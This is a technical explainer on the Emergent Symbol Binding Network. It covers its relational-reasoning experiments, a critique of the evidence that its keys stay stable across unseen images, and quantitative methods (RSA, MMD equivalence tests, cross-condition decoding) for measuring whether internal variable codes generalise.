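*Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) had already described a network, modelled on the brain, that used indirection to handle words in new roles. Some patches of simulated neurons hold words, and others stand for the roles in a sentence. A role patch stores the address of the patch that holds its word. To recall the patient in "Bob ate steak", the network activates the role patch for "patient", finds the address there, and opens the output of the patch at that address, which returns "steak".

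Kriete and colleagues trained their networks on 200 of the 1,000 sentences that ten words can form in three roles (agent, verb and patient). The hardest test used two words as patients that had never been patients in training. Only the full model, whose role patches store addresses, passed. Two simpler versions stored each word directly in a patch for its role, so they had learned no code for those two words as patients. The role patch in the full model only had to store an address it had stored before. Both words had appeared in other roles during training, so this test is milder than one with held-out entities. The input also specified each word's role.

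An earlier version of the ESBN could look up embeddings by key as well as keys by embedding. In Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, the controller also produced a query, which the network compared with the stored keys to retrieve a mixture of the stored embeddings. In the toy example, the query (1, 0, 0) would return mostly "ga". A decoder then turned the retrieved embedding into a picture, so the network could draw the missing item as well as choose it from a list.

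How well the network drew its answers depended on how its decoder was trained. When Sinha and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on all 100 pictures, the network drew nearly every answer correctly, even after its controller had trained on only 36 problems built from three pictures. When they trained all the parts together with some pictures withheld, the network still chose the right option almost every time but could hardly ever draw a withheld picture, presumably because the decoder had never learned how.

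The 2021 version dropped the drawing and added the confidence value. As a result, it finds the key (the variable) for an image (the value) but never fetches an image from its key. It therefore has only one direction of the two-way link that a computer program has between a name and a number.

### Four tasks built from 100 characters

Webb and colleagues made four tasks from their 100 images, which are Unicode characters.

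- In same/different discrimination, the network gets two images and reports whether they are the same.
- In relational match-to-sample, it gets a source pair and two target pairs, and it has to choose the target pair with the same relation as the source. If the source is two identical characters, the answer is the pair of identical characters, whichever characters those are.
- In distribution-of-three, the first row has three different images and the second row has two of them in some order. The network picks the missing one from four options, which are the three images of the first row and one other. The rule comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used non-verbal intelligence test.
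- In identity rules, the task with ABA, ABB and AAA rows, the network completes the second row.

The network can solve distribution-of-three in much the same way as it solves identity rules. The two images in the second row retrieve the keys for two of the first three places, and the correct option retrieves the key for the remaining place.

The regimes withhold 0, 50, 85 or 95 images, and same/different has another that withholds 98, since two images are enough to make a problem. Withholding more images shrinks the training set. With five images left, there are 40 training problems for same/different, 480 for relational match-to-sample and 360 for distribution-of-three. The paper's main text therefore describes the hardest setting as having a few hundred problems, but identity rules is an exception. Five images allow 7,200 distinct identity rules problems, and the training set has 8,640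 because the researchers repeated the AAA problems until they were as common as the others. Each score is the average of ten networks, each trained on a newly generated data set.

### Normalising within a problem

Every network in the comparison also had temporal context normalisation, a technique from Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*. Here "temporal context" means the images of the current problem. For each entry *k* of the embedding, the network takes the mean μ<sub>k</sub> and the standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> over those images and rescales:

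$$z'_{tk} = a\,\frac{z_{tk}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+b$$

The learned numbers *a* and *b* start at 1 and 0. At these values, an entry that takes the values 1, 2 and 3 over three images becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The values 101, 102 and 103 give the same result, as do 10, 20 and 30, because the step keeps the relations between the images and discards the absolute level and scale. Two more common techniques behave differently, because batch normalisation averages over unrelated problems and layer normalisation averages over the units that respond to a single image.

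The 2020 experiments tested temporal context normalisation on analogies between squares that differed in size, brightness or position. The networks trained on small, dim squares in one corner and were tested on larger, brighter ones progressively further away. On the furthest squares, the network scored 61.6% with temporal context normalisation, 30.8% with batch normalisation and 16.7% with no normalisation. Chance was one in seven. When the normalisation window mixed images from two neighbouring problems, the score on the furthest squares fell to 31.6%, so the technique needs someone to mark where each problem begins and ends.

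In the ESBN experiments, the window covered the whole problem, except in relational match-to-sample, where each pair had its own window. If a window contains two images, and an entry is *p* for one and *q* for the other, the mean is (*p* + *q*)/2 and the standard deviation is |*p* − *q*|/2. The normalised values are therefore 1 and −1 if *p* and *q* differ, however much they differ, and both 0 if they are equal.

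Normalising "ga" and "ti" as a pair gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose dot product is −2. Normalising the unrelated embeddings (1, 3) and (5, 0) also gives a dot product of −2. Two copies of "ga", or of any other embedding, both become (0, 0), so their dot product is 0. For two different embeddings, the dot product is minus the number of entries in which they differ. Training can change these dot products by changing *a* and *b*, but identical pairs still score highest.

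In same/different, then, the normalisation and the dot product between them do the whole comparison, for any images the encoder can tell apart. The controller only has to learn whether one confidence value is high or low. That makes it much less surprising that it can learn the task from four examples. The other networks received the same normalised embeddings, but as lists of 128 numbers whose pattern of 1s and −1s changes with the images, and nothing in their design reduces such a list to a single score. (Without normalisation the ESBN stayed at chance on this task.)

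### Accuracy on held-out images

Six networks in use around 2020 served as baselines for the ESBN, and all of them pass the image embeddings directly to the part that computes the answer. One was an LSTM without external memory. In the Neural Turing Machine, an LSTM reads and overwrites the rows of a memory matrix. The Relation Net applies one small network to every pair of images and adds up the results. The transformer had a single layer with eight attention heads. The other two, Metalearned Neural Memory and PrediNet, did no better than the best of these four in the hardest regimes.

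The table has the accuracy on held-out images in the hardest regime of each task, in per cent.

| | Same/different | Relational match-to-sample | Distribution-of-three | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in training | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training problems | 4 | 480 | 360 | 8,640 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
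| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| LSTM | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Relation Net | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |

The gap is widest in distribution-of-three, where every network except the ESBN was within ten points of chance. The identity rules results are harder to interpret. The other networks scored far above the 25% expected by chance, but they may not have learned any of the rule. A network that always picks an option already in the second row would solve every AAA problem and, if both images from that row are among the options, half of the ABA and ABB problems. It would score two thirds, almost exactly the transformer's score. This is a guess about what the networks did, but it shows that a network can score 67% on this task without distinguishing ABA from ABB.

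The ESBN's advantage is much smaller with more training images. With 15 images in training instead of five, the transformer scored 100% on same/different, 99.1% on relational match-to-sample, 92.7% on distribution-of-three and 92.0% on identity rules, and the plain LSTM did nearly as well. The ESBN scored between 99.5% and 100% on all four. The other designs could therefore extend these rules to new images after training on 15. The experiment is strong evidence that the ESBN learns these rules from far fewer images, but weaker evidence that the others cannot learn them in a general form.

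The Relation Net scored only 35.6% on the distribution-of-three task and 41.5% on the identity rules task, even with no images withheld. Webb and colleagues suggest that this is because it is built for relations between two things, and these rules relate three. With ten times as much training data, it learned both tasks and generalised to some extent.

The ESBN also learned faster. It got nearly every training problem right after 100 to 200 weight updates. The other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands on every task except same/different, which all of them learned within a few hundred.

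An external memory by itself seems to have added little. The Neural Turing Machine has one and the plain LSTM does not, yet their scores on distribution-of-three and identity rules differ by no more than about two points. Sinha and colleagues, who had a similar result with a simplified Neural Turing Machine, concluded that the split into two columns is what matters. However, the ESBN's controller also receives no embeddings, unlike the Neural Turing Machine's. None of the rivals combined a two-column memory with a controller that received the embeddings, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two differences. The 2021 paper leaves open whether such a strict division is necessary.

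All the competing networks were small and learned each task from scratch, from at most 10,000 problems (18,810 in same/different). Transformers with two or three layers generalised less well than the one with a single layer, as one would expect with so little data. The results compare designs of that period trained from scratch, so they cannot be extrapolated to large transformers pretrained on vast amounts of text or images.

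### Replacing parts of the network

A network might do well on held-out images because of its encoder. The standard encoder in these experiments had convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image and so generalise easily to new shapes. Webb and colleagues replaced it with a single layer of 128 units with random weights that they never trained. This encoder was therefore no more adapted to the training images than to the held-out ones.

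With the random encoder, the ESBN scored about as well as before. In the hardest regimes it had 100% on same/different, 93.8% on relational match-to-sample and 100% on both distribution-of-three and identity rules. The transformer fell to 50.6%, 46.8%, 26.9% and 27.5% on the same tasks, all close to chance. Unseen images account for only part of this drop, because the transformer reached just 47.8% on identity rules even with no images withheld. The transformer seems to need useful features, which a random layer does not bring out. The ESBN needs only embeddings that are alike for the same image and different for different ones, and random weights provide that.

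The second test removed the confidence value. Accuracy on same/different dropped to 50% in every regime, for the reason shown in the toy example. When the second image arrives, memory has only one row, so its softmax weight is 1 whatever the images are. Without the confidence value, the controller gets the same key for "ga ga" as for "ga ti" and can't learn to tell them apart. Accuracy on the other three tasks stayed about the same. Distribution-of-three and identity rules need only the best match among several rows. Relational match-to-sample took much longer to learn but reached 96.0% in the hardest regime, compared with 95.0% with the confidence value.

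The confidence value is one of several ways to supply the missing information. In another version, Webb and colleagues put one learned row in memory before each problem, so the second image had two rows to compare with. If the second image matched the first, nearly all the weight went to the first image's key. Otherwise, the network retrieved a mixture of the two keys. This version scored 100% on same/different in every regime.

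In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues showed that the recurrent controller can be replaced too. They used an ordinary feedforward network and added to each retrieved key a fixed vector that marks the current step. The new network matched or beat the original on the four tasks with about 800,000 parameters instead of 1.9 million. Without the step vectors, it still solved distribution-of-three but could not solve identity rules. The original controller therefore helps with identity rules at least partly by keeping track of the current step. Carzaniga and colleagues also repeated the original experiments with cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors so that an image always matches itself with a score of 1. This raised the original ESBN to 100% on relational match-to-sample,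 its weakest task.

### Where "the same" means the same pixels

The test images make the lookup unusually easy. There is only one picture of each character, so a recurring item is identical pixel for pixel, and even an untrained encoder gives it the same embedding each time. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose tests on datasets with many different pictures of each category, such as handwritten digits. A network would then have to treat two different drawings of a 7 as the same item, and success would depend much more on the encoder.

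Puebla and Bowers made the tasks harder in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Two shapes count as the same even if they are in different places in a picture, and the test shapes come in 13 styles that differ from the training style. Puebla and Bowers tested newer networks that separate a picture into objects, including one by Webb and others that also keeps relations apart from appearance. These networks often beat an ordinary image network on the simpler tasks but struggled with the harder ones, which require comparing the relation in one pair with the relation in another.

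The ESBN did less well on tasks that its designers had not chosen. Kerg and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, tested it on the "relational games", a set of tasks about shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, all but one of which are yes-or-no questions. All the networks used temporal context normalisation, and they were trained on one family of shapes and tested on others. When asked whether two objects were the same, the ESBN averaged 60.9% on one of the new families and a transformer averaged 96.3%. When asked whether one object was to the left of another, which the network has to work out from their brightness and position, the ESBN scored 49.9%, which is chance, and the transformer 96.0%. The ESBN did better than the transformer, 81.1% to 50.3%, on the game closest to identity rules, which asks whether two rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB or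 ABB.

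## What the first measurement of key overlap showed

High accuracy on withheld images does not prove that a network's keys are stable. Marcus's one-weight copying network handles new numbers with no code for a variable, and a network with changing keys can succeed if the part that reads them has learned to allow for the changes. In the 2020 version of the ESBN, Sinha and colleagues nevertheless argued from accuracy alone and did not examine the internal vectors of any network they tested. The ESBN almost always chose the right option however many images they withheld, and they concluded that it was binding fillers to abstract roles. The LSTM and the Neural Turing Machine scored lower as more images were withheld, and the researchers concluded that those networks relied on codes for particular images.

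Webb and colleagues examined the keys in an appendix to the 2021 paper. They expected the controller to represent variables in its keys, in which case the keys should not vary with the values bound to them. They took a network trained on distribution-of-three with 95 of the 100 images withheld, and collected the keys it wrote to memory and the keys it retrieved on both training and test problems. Then they plotted these keys using principal component analysis.

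### Principal component analysis

An ESBN key has 256 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 256 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the flat view of such a space in which the points are most spread out. It subtracts the mean of all the points and then looks for the direction along which they vary most:

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\sum_i\big(u\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\big)^2$$

Here the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the points, *x̄* is their mean, and *u* can be any vector of length 1. The direction that maximises the variance, *u*<sub>1</sub>, is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. To plot a key in two dimensions, one subtracts the mean and takes the dot products of the result with the first two components.

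The toy keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have three entries each, but three points always lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional plot reproduces the distances between them exactly. With more points, flattening to two dimensions usually shrinks some distances but never stretches any. Two keys that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but two keys that coincide in the plot may still differ in the other 254 directions.

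The hidden difference can be large. Suppose the training keys for three places sit at the corners of a triangle with sides 10 units long, and each test key is 3 units from the matching training key, always in the same direction, at right angles to the triangle. With equal numbers of training and test keys, the first two components account for 94% of the variation, and the test keys appear exactly on top of the training keys, even though the gap between them is almost a third of the distance between places.

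### Three plots of one network's keys

One plot shows the keys the network wrote at all nine steps of the training problems. The keys for steps 1 to 3 formed tight clusters, while those for steps 4 to 9 were more diffuse. Webb and colleagues explain that the network has to retrieve the keys for the first row reliably, while the later keys only have to not overlap with those three, which they appeared to do.

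Another plot compares the keys written in training problems with those written in test problems for steps 1 to 3. The two sets of keys were very similar at each step and overlapped completely at steps 1 and 2.

The last plot shows the keys retrieved from memory when an image from the first row appeared for the second time. Two of the three images reappear in the second row, and the missing one reappears among the answer options. The retrieved keys closely matched the written ones, and the training and test keys again overlapped heavily. Webb and colleagues concluded that the network had learned one code for each place in the first row, whatever image was there, and could find the right code even for an image very different from those in training.

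### What the algorithm settles before any training

Much of this overlap would have appeared no matter what the network had learned. Webb and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from their published algorithm.

The controller writes the key for an image before it receives the result of looking that image up. The key depends only on the controller's previous state and on what came back from memory at the previous step. It can therefore reflect comparisons among earlier images, but not the image stored beside it. (The one exception is indirect. The normalisation averages over all nine images, so a later image slightly changes the embeddings of earlier ones.)

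At step 1, the controller's state and the retrieved key are both all zeros in every problem, so the network always writes the same first key. The memory is still empty, so the first lookup returns zeros again. At step 2, the controller receives those zeros and starts from the state step 1 produced, which is also the same in every problem. The second key is therefore constant too. Both keys depend only on the network's weights and would be the same for photographs or random noise as for printed characters, so the overlap at steps 1 and 2 had to be complete.

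When the controller writes the third key, it has the result of one real lookup, in a memory with a single row. Softmax gives a single row a weight of 1, so

$$r_2=g_2\,(k_1\,\Vert\,c),\qquad c=\sigma(\gamma\,z_1\cdot z_2+\beta)$$

The gate *g*<sub>2</sub> and the key *k*<sub>1</sub> are constants, so only *c*, the confidence of the match between the second image and the first, can differ between problems. The images can therefore affect the third key only through *c*, a single number between 0 and 1.

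In distribution-of-three, that number probably varies little, because the first two images are always different and the normalisation pushes the dot products of different images well below zero. Each image that occurs once in each row and once among the options appears three times among the nine. The normalised entries have a mean of zero over the nine images, so such an image's dot products with all nine add up to zero. Its average dot product with the six other images must therefore be minus half its dot product with itself. At the initial settings, an image's dot product with itself averages the number of embedding entries that vary within the problem, which can be as high as 128. Dot products between different images are therefore typically tens below zero, and even −10 gives a confidence of only 0.00005. The third key would move noticeably only if the encoder gave the first two images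 unusually similar embeddings, or if training had changed the settings a lot.

Two other versions of the network have no confidence value, so their first three keys are all constants. One is the 2020 network of Sinha and colleagues. The other is the version from which Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value, which scored 99.8% on distribution-of-three in the hardest regime.

Images can affect a key substantially from step 4 onwards. By then the network has compared the third image with two stored ones, and the mixture it retrieves depends on which of the two the third image resembles more. The keys therefore start to spread out at the first step where the algorithm allows it, whether or not the task would tolerate spread earlier. Some of the spread may also be useful information. The first image of the second row retrieves the key for one of three places, so the fifth key can have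 three versions, one for each place.

### What training changes about the written keys

The first two keys are constants, but nothing in the algorithm makes them different from each other. Webb and colleagues set the controller's starting state and all its biases to zero, and an LSTM with zero state, zero biases and zero input produces zeros, so both keys are the zero vector before training. The separate clusters in the plots show that training made them different.

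Separation is also the result that a flat plot can establish, because flattening never increases the distance between points. The plots are therefore good evidence that the network had learned different keys for the three places of the first row. Learning different keys is a real achievement, but it is a different property from key stability.

Distribution-of-three does not seem to require different keys for the first and second images either. With 95 images withheld, the feedforward controller of Carzaniga and colleagues scored up to 98.9% on this task even without step vectors, compared with 99.5% for their re-run of the original network. A feedforward controller has no state, so it always gives the same output for the same input. If its first lookup returns zeros, as in the original, it receives zeros at both of the first two steps and writes the same key twice. Webb and colleagues had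 therefore analysed a task that a network can solve with one key for both images.

When Carzaniga and colleagues marked each step with a fixed random vector, accuracy on distribution-of-three was 99.7%. Evidently, a network can track position using untrained labels and generalise just as well. This fits the idea that keys act like arbitrary symbols, but it makes the emergence of the keys in training less important to the result.

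### Retrieving a clean key with an unseen image

The retrieved keys are a more informative test because the algorithm does not fix them in advance. Each retrieved key is a softmax-weighted mixture of all the stored keys, so it is close to a single stored key only if the current image matches one stored image much better than the others.

Suppose the memory holds three images, and the current image is a repeat of the first. If its dot products with the three are 10, 2 and 2, the weight on the right key is

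$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+e^{2}+e^{2}}\approx 0.999$$

If the dot products are 3, 2 and 2, the right key gets a weight of only 0.58, and each wrong key gets 0.21. With the toy keys, the controller would receive (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) instead of something very near (1, 0, 0). The two cases differ only in the encoder. The stored keys are the same, and the right image has the highest score in both. The weights depend only on the gaps between the scores, and when the two wrong keys have equal scores, the gap has to be a little over 5 to put 99% of the weight on the right key.

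The network in the appendix learned its encoder from five images, so the encoder was not guaranteed to separate new ones. The close match between retrieved and written keys on test problems indicates that the encoder, together with the normalisation, separated unseen images well enough for clean lookups.

Clean retrieval may not have been very difficult, however. Repeated images are pixel-identical, and normalisation makes an image score much lower against a different image than against itself. With 128 varying entries, the typical gap is well over 100, far larger than necessary for softmax to pick out the match. The ESBN also succeeded with an untrained random encoder, which suggests that clean retrieval did not depend on anything an encoder had learned.

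Normalisation seems to matter more than the learned encoder. Webb and colleagues also trained the ESBN without normalisation. With no images withheld, this network scored 99.98% on distribution-of-three, so it had learned the task. Its score fell to 97.4% with 50 images withheld, 92.4% with 85 and 62.0% with 95. By the argument above, its first two written keys were exactly as constant as those of the network that scored 99.7%. The errors on new images must therefore have come from the lookups, either as muddled mixtures of keys or as unfamiliar confidence values.

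A likely cause is that raw dot products grow with the length of the embeddings, so a stored image with a longer embedding can score higher than an exact repeat, and softmax then gives most of the weight to the wrong key. Webb and colleagues did not plot this network's keys. Comparing its retrieved keys with those of the successful network would have tested whether overlap falls when accuracy does.

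### The claim and the evidence for it

In the main text of the 2021 paper, Webb and colleagues report a high degree of overlap between the keys from training and test, and call the ability to bind values without affecting the variables "likely the basis" of the network's strong generalisation. "Likely" is a fair hedge, but the plots cover only the keys of one successful network. They include no network with unstable keys, so they can't show how instability would have affected generalisation.

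The plots also include no other comparison. An untrained ESBN would have passed the test on the first two written keys perfectly, with both at zero. The most useful comparison would have been with a network that could fail the test, such as the Neural Turing Machine, whose controller receives the image embeddings and can write vectors that change with them. Without such a comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the overlap in the plots is unusual.

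The appendix gives no number for the overlap, so "remarkably similar" at step 3 is a judgement by eye. It also doesn't report how much of the variation the two plotted components account for. The plots come from one network, whereas the accuracy figures in the paper are averages over ten.

The comparisons between training and test also leave out the cases where the keys could differ most. For written keys, they stop at step 3. For retrieved keys, they cover only three of the six lookups after the first row. In two of the other lookups, an image from the second row appears for a third time, among the options. Memory already holds two identical copies of its embedding, so softmax must split the weight equally between a key from the first row and a key from the second. The remaining lookup is for the one option that is new to the problem, and it returns a mixture of poor matches. The controller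 has to process all six results to reach an answer, and the three left out of the comparisons are not clean keys for a place.

Identity rules would have been a harder test of the written keys. When the first row is ABA, the right answer is the first image in the second row, and the key beside that image is the fourth. The network writes this key after comparing the third image with the first two, so the key can vary with the images. It might reasonably have three versions, one for each pattern. The key would be stable if it were the same for all ABA problems, whichever images they contained, but the algorithm does not guarantee that it will be exactly the same.

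By 2023 the claim had become stronger. In their review of related networks, Webb and colleagues write that the ESBN uses "precisely the same representation for a given role", whatever fills it, and that separating the two streams "guarantees" abstract representations in the control pathway. The algorithm proves this for the first two written keys, but the claim is too strong for the later written keys and for the retrieved keys, because softmax weights never reach zero. The separation guarantees that the controller's representations depend on the images only through their similarities, as the review also states. Two problems with different patterns of similarity can therefore produce different keys in the same place.

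### The 2022 check

Ameya Daigavane, Ansh Khurana and two colleagues re-examined the keys in a 2022 ICLR Blog Track post. They trained the ESBN with its published settings on all four tasks, with five images in training and 95 unseen. They plotted three principal components instead of two, which together covered more than 90% of the variation in each task. They also followed the written keys from their initial values through the first 100 training steps.

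They observed that the keys "seem to be independent of the actual image being encoded". On same/different, they found that the network learned to separate the keys for its two steps, and that these keys did not depend on the image. The independence was inevitable, because a same/different problem has only two images and the first two keys are constants. The separation did come from training, but nothing on this task directly rewards it, because the problem ends before another image arrives and the network never looks up the second key.

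The check extends the original analysis to three more tasks and resolves the question of how much variation the plots cover. The plots still omit up to a tenth of the variation, which is more than the hidden shift in the triangle example needed. The ICLR Blog Track abstract accurately describes the check as a "qualitative validation" of the paper's claims about generalisation, since, like the original analysis, it relies on looking at plots of a network that works. Its observation matters most for identity rules, where the fourth key could have varied with the images and the network needs that key to answer.

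## How to measure whether a key stays the same

In 2021 and 2022, researchers plotted the ESBN's keys and judged by eye whether the keys for training images and held-out images overlapped. Several numerical measures from neuroscience, statistics and research on the inner workings of language models could replace that judgement. They can give opposite results for the same keys, which is easiest to see with keys small enough to work through by hand.

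Suppose a network has written these six keys:

| | "ga" (training) | "ti" (training) | "wo" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Second item | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |

The first entry depends only on the variable and the second only on the entity. The unseen syllable "wo" pushes the second entry further than either training syllable does. A real network would write many keys for each cell, because the rest of the problem varies too.

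### Distances within and between variables

The most direct measure compares two average distances. Let *k<sub>v,e</sub>* be the key for variable *v* when entity *e* fills it:

$$W=\operatorname*{mean}_{v,\;e\,\in\,\text{training},\;e'\in\,\text{held-out}}\lVert k_{v,e}-k_{v,e'}\rVert,\qquad B=\operatorname*{mean}_{e,\;u\neq v}\lVert k_{u,e}-k_{v,e}\rVert$$

*W* is how far a key moves, on average, when a held-out entity replaces a training entity. *B* is how far it moves when the variable changes and the entity stays the same. The ratio *W*/*B* is 0 for a perfectly stable key.

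In the example, the key for "wo" is 4 units from the key for "ga" and 3 from the key for "ti" for every variable, so *W* is 3.5. *B* is 3, so the ratio is 1.17, which means that a new syllable moves the key further on average than a change of variable does. Swapping one training syllable for the other moves the key by only 1 unit, a ratio of 0.33, so an experimenter who measured only the training syllables would have thought the keys fairly stable.

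This measure uses every entry of a key, including the dimensions that a plot omits. But it weights all directions equally, even any that the controller ignores.

### Comparing similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with the distances between all pairs of vectors. Neuroscientists use it to compare a brain region with a model, or one brain with another. *Representational geometry* explains that with this method they don't have to match individual neurons in one system to units in the other. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to test a hypothesis by comparing the matrix of distances it predicts with the measured one.

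The measured distances between keys can be compared with two predicted distance matrices. If keys represent variables, two keys should be close when they have the same variable and far apart otherwise. If keys represent entities, they should be close when they have the same entity. The six keys in the example form 15 pairs, whose measured distances have a correlation of 0.47 with the variable prediction (0 for the same variable, 1 for different ones) and 0.14 with the entity prediction. Without "wo", the correlation with the variable prediction is 0.998.

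The two predictions differ only if the same entity fills different variables in different problems. If "ga" were always first and "ti" always second, the two predicted matrices would be identical. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore made four prompts from each set of tokens, so that the same token was sometimes A and sometimes B. When the prompts are suitably ordered, a code for variables gives two solid blocks of high similarity, and a code for tokens gives diagonal bands. Their matrix contained both patterns.

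A low correlation with the entity prediction is weak evidence that the keys carry no information about entities. In the example, the correlation is only 0.14, although the second entry identifies the syllable. The prediction assumes that all different entities are equally far apart, but "wo" is much further from the other two syllables than they are from each other.

Large but irrelevant differences can also dominate the matrix. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that RSA can mislead when some features drive a representation more than others, and that Euclidean distance is sensitive to variance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of deep networks without nonlinearities, finds that such networks can compute the same function with quite different similarity matrices. In these networks,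 RSA tracks function reliably only if the type of solution allows just one matrix. A poor match to the variable prediction therefore does not prove that a network fails to use variables.

### Comparing whole distributions

*W* is above zero whenever keys vary at all, even if held-out entities cause no more variation than training entities do. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) allows for this by comparing the similarity between two samples with the similarity inside each. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give its closed form:

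$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from *P* (say, the training keys for one variable), *y* and *y*′ are independent draws from *Q* (the held-out keys for the same variable), and κ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how far apart two keys can be and still count as similar. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If κ is the dot product, the MMD compares only the means, so it would be zero for training keys at (3, 0) and (3, 2) and held-out keys both at (3, 1).

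With σ = 1, the squared MMD between the first item's training keys and its "wo" key in the example is 1.79, and between the training keys for the first and second items it is 1.59. With σ = 10, these values are 0.12 and 0.09. An MMD value therefore means little without the kernel width and something to compare it with. These values are biased upwards because they include each key's similarity to itself. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) has an unbiased version that leaves those terms out, but it needs at least two keys in each sample, and the example has only one "wo" key for each variable.

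The MMD between training and held-out keys measures key overlap, which is a weaker property than key stability. Suppose a network trains on 95 images and five are held out. If the key for each variable changes a great deal from image to image, but the held-out keys fall in the same region as the training keys, the MMD could still be close to zero.

A claim of overlap is a claim that two things are the same, which ordinary statistical tests cannot support. They start by assuming no difference and look for evidence against that. Liu and Gandy point out that failing to find a difference may only mean that there was too little data, and that with enough data such a test will always find some difference, however trivial. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin θ, and the experimenter may call them equivalent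 only if the data count strongly against that:

$$H_0:\ \text{MMD}(P,Q)\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \text{MMD}(P,Q)<\theta$$

For keys, a sensible margin θ would be a small fraction of the MMD between two variables, measured with the same kernel. Liu and Gandy show how to set θ from the data, as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a given reliability. Their tests assume independent samples. If a thousand keys come from problems built out of five images, they are not independent samples of how images affect keys, so the number of images matters more than the number of problems.

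### Decoding the variable for an unseen entity

A decoder is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's internal vectors to find out what information can be read from them. For the two variables in the example, a linear decoder classifies a key *k* as "first item" if *w*·*k* + *b* is above zero, where *w* and *b* are learned from examples. To test whether the code carries over to new entities, the experimenter trains the decoder only on keys from training entities and tests it on keys from held-out entities.

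In the example, the best dividing line for the four training keys is halfway between the two columns of points, where the first entry is 1.5. Both "wo" keys fall on the correct side, so the decoder gets 100% on the unseen entity. By this measure the keys generalise perfectly, although their distance ratio was poor.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, named this kind of score cross-condition generalisation performance and used it to define an abstract code. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. After every 50 to 70 trials the correct response to every picture reversed without warning, so the monkey had to keep track of which set of responses applied, which the paper calls the context. Context and two other binary properties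 defined eight types of trial, four in each context. Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the context from three of the four types in each context, then tested it on the remaining type from each.

Ordinary decoding, which trains and tests on the same types of trial, can succeed where cross-condition decoding fails. Just after a picture appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was at chance. Just before the picture appeared, ordinary decoding from the anterior cingulate cortex was also about 90% accurate, and cross-condition performance was about 80%. Codes that generalise across conditions also seem to matter more for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for context fell in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding did not change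 significantly.

More than one kind of code can pass this test. In a clustered code, all the vectors for one context sit close together, which corresponds to key stability in the strict sense. In a factorised code, one direction carries the context and other directions carry other things, as in the six keys. Bernardi and colleagues found that a test for clustering alone would have detected an abstract code for context only in the hippocampus, although all three areas had one.

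Their companion measure, the parallelism score, needs no decoder. It is the average cosine of the angle between each pair of differences *d<sub>e</sub>* = *k*<sub>first,*e*</sub> − *k*<sub>second,*e*</sub>, with one difference for each entity *e*. They did not assume which conditions to pair, so they tried all pairings and kept the highest score. In the example, every difference is (3, 0) and the score is 1. But parallel differences don't guarantee that a decoder will generalise. If the keys for "wo" were (1, 4) and (0, 4), the score would still be 1, but both keys would fall on the "second item" side of the line.

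When there are few entities, a high score can arise by chance because randomly placed points sometimes line up. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the average vector for each condition to a random position, kept the shape of the noise around it, and recomputed the score many times to find out how high it could get by chance. They also note that the monkeys already knew the test conditions well, although the decoder had not been trained on them. Similarly, a neural network may have been trained on entities that were held out from the decoder. A claim about unseen entities therefore requires test entities that were absent from the training of both the network and the decoder.

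A linear decoder can also miss a code that is present. Suppose a network represents a filler *f*, which is either 1 or −1, as (*f*, 0) when it comes first and (0, *f*) when it comes second. This is a small tensor product. No straight line separates the first-position vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), from the second-position vectors, (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the squares of their entries do. For this reason, *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), a study of how language models represent who did what to whom, also tries decoders that multiply entries together. It tests each decoder on a pair of concepts left out of its training data.

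### Checking that the entity is missing from the key

The reverse check is to train a decoder to name the entity from the key. If the key is the same for every entity, the decoder should fail. A decoder can't name an entity it never saw in training, so the experimenter has to split the data by problem, training on some problems that contain "wo" and testing on other problems that contain it. In the worked example the decoder succeeds because the key's second entry is different for each syllable.

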